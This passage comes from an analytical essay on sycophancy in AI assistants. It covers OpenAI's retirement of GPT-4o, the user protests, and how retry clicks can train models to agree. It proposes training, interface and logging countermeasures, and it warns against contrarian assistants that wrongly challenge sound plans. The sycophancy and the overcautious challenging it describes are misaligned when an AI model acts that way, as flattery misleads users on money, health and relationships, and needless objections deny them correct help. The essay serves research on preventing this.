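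Lost revenue may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o. Ticong (2025), in *‘We Hear You’: OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, connected the decision to people cancelling. OpenAI (2026) later cited only feedback, saying that some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

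OpenAI gave that explanation on 29 January 2026, when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima, notes that only paying users had access and that they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Estimates of the number of people vary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000, while the Journal report said it could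 be hundreds of thousands. A company that uses a model's usage to decide its future also influences that usage by where it puts the model in the menu.

The Journal's sources give the strongest evidence that an agreeable model can be good for business. People involved in training GPT-4o said colleagues credited it with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. They also said OpenAI had trained updates to it on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. But GPT-4o brought other improvements, including the ability to work with images and sound. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model, before anyone could have grown attached to its manner. We therefore can't tell from the growth how much users valued agreement.

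OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o anyway. Officials said in internal meetings that this was partly because they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to the Journal, which cited people briefed on the decision. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and a killing. The plaintiffs' lawyers said their cases had forced OpenAI to act, but few people were still using GPT-4o by then, so retiring it also cost the company relatively little. The retention illustration assumes that every lost user costs a company the same amount, but one lawsuit or scandal can cost far more than a cancelled subscription.

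### Warmth, familiarity and agreement

The protests show that people can become strongly attached to a model, but they are weaker evidence that people wanted it to agree with them. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6,270 accounts and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of the roughly 22,900 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the change, 37% mentioned trust and the relationship with the model, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

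Agreement wasn't one of Wu's categories, so these figures can't show how many people wanted it. Someone who missed GPT-4o's "emotional support" might have meant that it listened patiently, or that it always took their side. The Journal reports that admirers praised how it affirmed and validated their feelings, but those admirers may not have distinguished its warmth from its agreement.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% described an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users found GPT-5 less creative, and one complained that it ignored their emotions. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. Among the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% also made demands about users' rights,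 compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The group of 31 is small, but the difference suggests that a gentler transition might have caused less anger even if GPT-5 had been the same.

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment didn't know which model they were using. They rated GPT-5.2 as more useful and more enjoyable than GPT-4o, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again, a difference nearly four times the size of the penalty for extra sycophancy. The tasks gave people little reason to want comfort, so the result doesn't contradict the protesters. But it suggests that much of GPT-4o's appeal came from long use or emotional conversations, rather than from qualities any new user would prefer.

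Tone can also attract people by itself. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier style modestly affected how people saw an AI. To learn whether its users value warmth or agreement, a company could offer two equally warm assistants, only one of which corrects mistakes, and compare how many people still use each after several months.

The protests provide little evidence about switching to rivals. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, and Lai found few accounts of people moving elsewhere. People who quietly left for Gemini or Claude had less reason to keep posting under the hashtag, so both counts probably miss many of them. Lai attributes how few accounts there were to users seeing their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o itself. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A user who thinks this way can't keep the relationship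 by moving to a competitor, so protesting is the only option left.

Subscription figures can also fail to reflect how many people are put off by flattery. Some of the Reddit users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* kept using ChatGPT, but only for practical tasks. A company that counted subscribers would record no loss, although these people had stopped trusting its assistant with the questions where honest disagreement matters most.

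### Why companion apps may differ

Companion apps sell a relationship, so a user who feels judged has lost part of what they were paying for. Wu cites interviews with 18 Replika users in which feeling accepted and not judged was important to how the relationship developed. People also often talk to companions about feelings and quarrels, where bad advice is hard to recognise afterwards. In the retention illustration, if only 10 of the 50 people discovered that their companion had endorsed a bad plan, the company would lose 1.5 users by agreeing with all 50 and 5 by challenging them.

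Attachment can weaken this incentive, because leaving a companion is more painful than leaving a search tool. Suppose long-standing users are only a fifth as likely to leave for either reason. The company would then lose 1 user by challenging them and 0.3 by agreeing, so the gap would shrink from 3.5 users to 0.7. A company that cared only about retention would have the strongest reason to flatter newcomers, and would risk losing fewer users by being honest with those who were already attached. But the newcomers might by then have grown attached to a companion that never challenged them, and could experience any later honesty as a change of character.

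Lai describes how Replika's users grieved when the company removed erotic role-play in 2023, and some felt that their companion had died. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users recreated their companion's persona on another service. People who think of a companion as a portable character can therefore switch apps, and they may choose whichever one lets them recreate the character most faithfully, including its habit of agreeing.

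General assistants may be entering the same market. In the three-week study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot. Feeling understood accounted for much of the difference, and that feeling grew during the study even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people.

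These are modest differences in what people said they were inclined to do, and the participants hadn't chosen their chatbot. But they raise the possibility that some of the use an agreeable assistant gains replaces conversations with friends rather than use of other companies' assistants. A friend has no commercial reason to avoid telling the baker that her plan is bad.

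## Training, interface and logging choices that protect disagreement

A company can protect warranted disagreement without removing the retry button. Rerolls make later models more agreeable only if users reroll responses that disagree with them more often than responses that agree, the new responses sometimes change stance, the company records the kept response as the better one, and it acts on that record. Preventing any one of these conditions protects later models, but only some ways of doing so also help the user who is rerolling now. The training measures have some experimental support, though not from studies of rerolls. Most of the interface and logging measures are untested proposals.

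### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop preference training from making a model more sycophantic. A company using it would still collect biased preferences, but during training the penalty would cancel their effect on the model's tendency to agree with users.

As before, idealised training at optimisation strength β gives a response with reward *r* a weight of e^(β*r*). If *m*₁ is the average weight of the agreeing responses and *m*₀ is the average weight of the corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀. The developer wants training not to make agreement with a false belief more likely, and otherwise wants to stay as close as possible to the model ordinary training would produce. Shapira and colleagues measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs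 from another.

This divergence has two parts. One depends on how often the model agrees, and the other on how it divides its probability among the agreeing responses and among the corrections. The developer's constraint concerns only how often the model agrees, so the closest permitted model leaves those divisions alone and shrinks every agreeing response by the same factor, *m*₀/*m*₁. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies its weight by e^(−βλ). Setting e^(−βλ) equal to *m*₀/*m*₁ gives

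λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀).

If *m*₁ is smaller than *m*₀, ordinary training would already reduce agreement, so the penalty is zero.

In the reroll example, agreement had a weight of 5 and a challenge had a weight of 1 at strength 1. A penalty of ln 5, or 1.61, keeps agreement at 20% instead of letting it rise to 56%. In the example where one correction in ten was outstanding, the penalty is 0.40 at a strength of 0.5. It is zero at a strength of 2, because strong optimisation favoured the outstanding corrections even without a penalty.

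To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which prompts convey a false belief and which responses endorse it, and has to sample enough responses to estimate the two averages. Doing this for every prompt would take too much work, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. The single penalty controls only the average rate of agreement. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time on every prompt, and the reward favours agreement 5 to 1 on half of them and is neutral on the rest. At strength 1, a single penalty of about 1.0 keeps average agreement at 20%, but agreement rises to 32% on the first half and falls to 8% on the other half.

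Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

Detecting agreement is the hard part, because a model penalized for detectable agreement may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as praising the baker's courage and asking when the new price starts. The developer may also wrongly label a sound plan as a false belief. If the reward is otherwise neutral, a penalty of 1.61 at strength 1 then cuts correct agreement from 80% to 44%.

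The penalty also doesn't reduce sycophancy that a model already has, because it only prevents an increase. The open models that Yang and colleagues tested gave sycophantic advice about three-quarters of the time or more before preference training began.

### Balancing preference data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims, and for users who seem open or closed to disagreement, then reweighting it before training. This is meant to keep a reward model from learning to reward agreement in general.

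Suppose a company has 1,000 mixed pairs, each with one agreeing and one challenging response. In 800 pairs the user's claim is sound, and agreement wins 80% of the time. In the other 200 the claim is mistaken, and agreement wins 30% of the time. Agreement wins 700 pairs in total, so a reward model that can't distinguish sound claims from mistaken ones will favour it by 2.3 to 1. If the company gives the two groups equal total weight, the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1.

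Reweighting can also backfire. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred validation even more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, so giving the invalid claims more weight would strengthen the reward for agreement. The company would first need new judgements on those pairs from people with no stake in the dispute. HH-RLHF is a better candidate for reweighting, because the preference for validation there was much weaker on invalid moral claims.

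This proposal is untested, and it requires someone to decide which claims are valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples (92%), and it has separate labels for contested claims and for claims that rest on faith or values. A company that labelled such claims "right" or "wrong" instead would train its own opinions into the model.

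### Curating the examples that models imitate

Better examples in supervised fine-tuning could lower *p* before any reroll. This would help individual users directly and leave less agreement for later preference training to amplify.

Yang and colleagues argue that developers should select and improve their data throughout training, starting with pretraining data. Sycophancy in the models they tested was mostly in place by the end of fine-tuning.

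The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is stronger evidence that such examples matter, because training on just 3,667 warmer replies made five models noticeably less accurate. A developer could presumably use a similar number of examples to teach polite, accurate correction. Some examples should answer sound plans with a plain "yes", or the model may learn to object even to sound plans.

Deleting suspect datasets is riskier than adding good examples. Datasets involving personas scored high on Yang and colleagues' measure, but they may also teach a model to stay in character or write convincing dialogue. The developer can test this by training one copy of the model with the dataset and one without it, which is expensive for a large model but affordable for a small one.

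### Keeping clicks out of the reward

The simplest way to keep a model from learning agreement through rerolls is not to use them as a training target. Meta's researchers reached a similar conclusion about continued chats and thumbs-up ratings.

Many rerolls follow real failures, so ignoring them would waste useful information. A company could use rerolls to choose which messages to review, send both responses to annotators without revealing which one the user discarded, and train on the annotators' judgement. The annotators can recognise whether a discarded answer misread the user's costs or got them right. This costs more than counting clicks and shows private conversations to more people.

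Even if a company stops training on clicks, they can still influence which models it releases. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release and, in some cases, let users opt in to a trial to give feedback before launch. These promises address the actual mistake, which was releasing a model because users liked it. A company that keeps them will sometimes delay a popular model because a few testers are uneasy, and the testers will sometimes be wrong.

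tianpan.co suggests a warning sign: if a new model lowers reroll rates equally across all kinds of request, the company should suspect sycophancy. This is an untested rule, and a model that was simply better at everything would also trigger it. It would be more informative to compare messages that contain a mistaken claim with messages that contain no claim at all. An agreeable model has little advantage when someone asks for a packing list, so a fall in rerolls concentrated on mistaken claims is more suspicious. Even then, someone has to read a sample of the answers, because the model may have become better at explaining corrections.

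### Training personas to change only their tone

If every persona reaches the same judgement, the baker can choose a warmer voice without getting a worse answer. Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions that combined friendliness with strict rules about evidence, and their results show that developers can achieve much of this consistency without retraining.

Developers could train a model to keep the same judgement in every persona, though this method is untested. The model first answers each message with no persona, and the developer checks the answer. The model then writes the same judgement in every persona, and a checker rejects any version that loses the conclusion, an important number or a serious risk. The developer trains the model on the remaining versions.

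The checker should also reject unearned validation, because such validation may explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models endorsed more false beliefs. Many of the messages should show an emotional user stating a mistaken belief, since the warm models did worst on those.

Moral questions are harder because there may be no correct answer to check against, but the developer can still require personas to be consistent. If a blunt persona tells someone she owes her sister an apology, the friendly persona shouldn't tell her she did nothing wrong. But a mistaken judgement would then appear in every persona, and a user who switched between them would take the repetition as confirmation. Fictional characters need an exemption, because a story can require a villain to say things that are wrong and leave them uncorrected.

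### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The latest version dates from 29 October 2026 and rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A persona that led ChatGPT to leave out the baker's arithmetic would seem to violate that value. An earlier update, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

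Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what the user really wants. It asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or consequences she has overlooked, and to help her reflect without deciding for her. For the baker, that means showing her the £750 loss, then helping her announce the price cut if she still wants it.

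It is less clear how far this binds a persona. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override some of the Spec's principles, so the protection depends on which ones OpenAI lets them override. For example, in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) let users and developers adjust the model's default of objectivity, but barred third parties from using customisation in ChatGPT to introduce biases or omissions that could keep people from forming informed opinions. Under that rule, a user could ask for a persona that only supported her views, but another company couldn't secretly impose one on her. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

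The 2025 version also contains a good model for testing personas. OpenAI illustrates fairness with two students, Mike and Maria, who submit the same proof and should receive the same score. A persona test would change only the persona, not the baker or her plan, and check that the verdict stays the same.

Anthropic's constitution, its equivalent document for Claude, emphasizes character more and rules less, as Mowshowitz points out. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies and to be tactful without being dishonest. Under it, businesses may give Claude a different name and personality, but may not use a persona to make it abandon its principles.

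Promises like these don't interrupt any step of the selection process by themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. One difficult case is whether a friendly persona should press the point with a baker who has already told her staff.

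The Model Spec's promises are more useful when someone tests whether models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's test suite for doing this. Running the suite once for each persona would be a natural extension. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Spec also includes public commitments about how the company intends to train and deploy its models. A commitment not to treat every response a user keeps as one the user prefers would fit there.

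### Keeping the discarded answer in view

Some apps are designed in a way that makes it hard to compare answers. *Response regeneration* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, recommends replacing the original response with the new one and removing every message after it, so that the conversation stays consistent.

An app can stay consistent without deleting any responses if it stores each one as the start of its own branch, along with the messages that follow, and sends the model only the branch the user is reading. tianpan.co describes two versions of this, one with arrows or numbered tabs for moving between responses and one with separate threads that preserve whole conversations. It also cites Midjourney's grid of four pictures, which presents several results as equals before the user has rejected any.

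Showing rerolled answers as branches protects the user more than it protects later models. A baker who can see three warnings beside one endorsement has the information she needs to discount the endorsement. Branches also give the company better data, because she can go back to the first answer and continue from there.

The evidence for showing several answers together is indirect and mixed. The laboratory tasks described earlier favour it, but in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment a single agreeing adviser made people more likely to keep a wrong answer. An app that displays the count, such as "three of four answers advise against this", might help with that, though it could make a shared error look like proof. The main drawback of branches is clutter, which is a real problem on a phone.

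Limiting rerolls is a cruder alternative. If each try has a 20% chance of producing agreement, cutting a determined user from ten tries to three lowers her chance of getting it from 89% to 49%. tianpan.co proposes a gentler version, in which the app allows two rerolls, asks for a reason at the third, and offers to help rewrite the prompt at the fourth. The site reports that this reduces rerolls by 40–60%, but gives no source. A limit also stops people from replacing bad answers, and Character.AI's users were furious about the limit on that app.

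### Asking why, and offering a rewrite

tianpan.co proposes asking users once per session why they rerolled, with one-tap options such as "too long", "wrong topic", "factually off" or simple curiosity about what else the model would say. This would weaken the link between keeping a response and counting it as better, because the company could leave curious users and people who wanted fewer words out of its data on quality.

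The proposed list has no option for someone who dislikes the conclusion. The baker would have to pick "factually off", and the company would record a correct sum as an error. The app could add "I see it differently" and invite her to say what the assistant has missed. If she types that her loaves cost £1.50 to make, the next answer will be better than any reroll. The company should treat "factually off" as a reason to check the answer, not as proof that it was wrong.

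Some people will skip the question about why they rerolled, and others won't admit or realize that they wanted agreement. Their answers are therefore more useful for removing harmless rerolls from the data than for counting rerolls made to get agreement. tianpan.co advises against requiring an answer at the first reroll, because people in a hurry may abandon the chat.

Many users who want a different tone or length don't need a new answer. An app could offer "shorter" and "gentler" buttons beside the retry button and have the model rewrite the existing response. A rewrite should change the conclusion less often than a reroll, because models tend to repeat a verdict that is still in the conversation, as Huang and Zhang found. The remaining rerolls would also be easier to interpret, since fewer would be about style.

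The same tendency preserves mistakes, so users still need a plain retry button for wrong answers. A rewrite meant to sound kinder can also drop a warning, and the app would need to check for that.

### Telling the user when the answer has reversed

When a new response contradicts the one it replaces, the app could display a notice such as "The previous answer predicted that your profit would fall, but this one predicts that it would rise." The baker would then know that at least one of the answers is wrong, which she may not realise if the second is simply friendlier. The model could still change its stance, but she would be more likely to notice.

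A second model would have to compare the responses, and its false alarms could easily outnumber the real reversals. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 rerolls reverse the conclusion. If the second model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will issue 36 correct notices and 48 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would make almost four in five notices correct.

The notice should appear whichever way the answer changes. If it appeared only when a warning turned into an endorsement, users would wrongly learn to always trust the first answer. As with the other interface measures, a company could test it by showing it to a random half of users and asking them a week later what they decided and why. No notice will help if the baker takes her question to another company's app, unless she also pastes in the first answer.

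### What to record

If a log records only that the user discarded response A and kept response B, a reader can't tell whether response A was wrong or the user rejected a correct answer. The table lists what a more useful log would include.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every response, in the order shown, and any return to an earlier one | Separating the response the user preferred from the last one she happened to see |
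| The action: reroll, rewrite, edited message, typed "try again", new persona or new model | Excluding cases where the context changed |
| Persona, custom instructions and whether memory was on | Finding personas that change the verdict |
| Exact model version and thinking level | Comparing like with like |
| Whether the user chose the change of model | Excluding retirements and automatic switches |
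| The user's stated reason, if any | Removing rerolls about length, tone or curiosity |
| Whether each response agreed with the user's claim, challenged it or did neither | Counting mixed pairs |
| Whether the claim was valid, and who or what judged it | Telling warranted disagreement from wrongful challenges |

Typing "try again" needs its own entry because, as Cloudscape Design System explains, it sends the model a new message.

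Logs need to record the exact model version because products change under the same name. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for free users, subscribers to its cheap Go plan and signed-out users, but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A log that recorded only "GPT-6" would mix the two versions. OpenAI also plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, and nobody should count the users it moves that day as having rejected Sol.

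### A randomised check on reroll pairs

A small experiment could measure how inaccurately reroll logs reflect what users prefer. When someone presses retry, the app generates a new response. For a random sample of retries, it shows the old and new responses side by side, in random order and without marking which came first, and lets the user continue from either.

Suppose the sample includes 480 mixed pairs on mistaken claims, in the same proportions as the earlier example. In 400 of them the user retried a correction and got an agreement, and in 80 the reverse happened. Logging the newer response as preferred would score these pairs 5 to 1 for agreement, though the users' actual choices might be quite different.

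| What the user retried | Pairs | Agreement preferred, according to an ordinary log | Agreement chosen side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correction, replaced by an agreement | 400 | 400 | 240 |
| An agreement, replaced by a correction | 80 | 0 | 24 |
| All mixed pairs | 480 | 400 | 264 |

With these hypothetical choices, users favour agreement by 264 to 216, or 1.2 to 1. Training at strength 1 on that ratio would raise agreement from 20% to about 23%, rather than to 56%. The 55% share favouring agreement has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so this sample would rule out a ratio close to 5 to 1. At the reroll rates assumed earlier, the company would need about 5,000 messages containing mistaken claims to find 480 mixed pairs.

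The comparison measures only what users prefer, so the company should also have independent reviewers judge the same pairs without seeing the users' choices. If the reviewers favoured the correction by 5 to 1, the users' odds of choosing agreement would be about six times the reviewers'. Correcting the log would then solve only part of the problem, and the company should train on the reviewers' judgements.

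Users who press retry aren't typical, so the company could also show two responses to a random sample of users who haven't pressed it. Many apps already ask users to compare responses this way. If the model produced both responses naturally, nobody has to write bad advice for the experiment, and anyone who sees a false endorsement also sees the correction beside it. The company should still exclude emergencies and questions about self-harm.

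### Protecting users' privacy

A fuller log also intrudes more on users' privacy. It would hold answers that users thought they had deleted, along with the company's opinion on whether those users were wrong about their marriages, health or money. An employer, an insurer or a divorce lawyer might want that information.

Much of the analysis doesn't require keeping the conversations. The 5 to 1 ratio requires only two counts for each model version and persona: how often an agreement replaced a challenge, and how often a challenge replaced an agreement. An automated grader could label the responses soon after the chat, update the counts and discard the text. The company could also withhold counts for very small groups, because those counts might identify someone.

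If the company keeps only counts, nobody can go back and correct the grader's mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full text only from users who agree to it, for a short, stated time, with names and account details removed. If a user deletes a chat, the company should delete its hidden branches too. People who agree to share their chats may differ from those who don't, but the company can compare the two groups' counts to see how much that matters.

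### Testing whether corrections hold

A user with a retry button and a menu of personas can get many answers, so a test that samples one answer from one persona will overestimate how reliably an assistant corrects her. A better test samples many answers to the same message from every persona and records whether all of them include the correction. Each mistaken plan should be paired with a sound version that differs in one fact. The baker's plan works well here because it loses money if a loaf costs £3.50 to make and raises her profit if it costs £1.50.

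Suppose a tester has 100 mistaken plans and their twins, and draws ten responses in each of four personas, making 40 responses per plan.

| Assistant | Average correction rate | Plans corrected in all 40 responses | Sound plans wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 5% of the time on every plan | 95% | 13% | 4% |
| Fails half the time on ten plans and never on the rest | 95% | 90% | 4% |
| Challenges everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

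The assistants in the top two rows look identical on an ordinary test, but a persistent user could eventually get the first to agree with almost any plan and the second to agree with only a tenth of plans. The developer would also fix them differently, by improving the first assistant's general reliability and the second assistant's answers on ten particular plans.

An assistant that corrects the user forty times in a row could still have a 7% chance of agreeing on each try, and a tester would need about 300 responses to rule out a 1% chance. It makes sense to start with a few dozen responses and draw hundreds only for high-stakes questions.

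Because users can switch between companies' models, an outside tester could run the same plans through several of them. If three models each keep objecting to 90 of the 100 plans, all three keep objecting to between 70 and 90, depending on how much their failures overlap. No single company can prevent users from switching to a model that agrees, but it can at least keep its own model from dropping its objections.

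### The risk of training a contrarian

Any measure that discourages agreement can also discourage correct agreement. The risk is greatest when the developer tracks only one kind of mistake. For example, the main score used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues counts failures to challenge bad claims. They classify a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback, but the score doesn't penalise it, so a developer who optimised for that score alone could end up with an assistant that objects to everything.

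Most plans are probably sound, so even a low rate of wrongful challenges can do a lot of damage. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 plans are mistaken. A moderate assistant that challenges 90% of the mistaken plans and 1% of the sound ones makes 45 correct challenges and about 10 wrongful ones. A stricter assistant that challenges 99% of the mistaken plans and 10% of the sound ones catches four or five more mistakes but makes about 85 more wrongful challenges. Only about a third of its challenges are correct.

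Users of the stricter assistant would have good reason to doubt its objections, so their rerolls would favour agreement. After seeing it object to several sound ideas, the baker would be more likely to ignore its warning that the price cut would lose money. A developer can guard against this by first setting a maximum rate of wrongful challenges, then choosing the version within that limit whose corrections hold up best.
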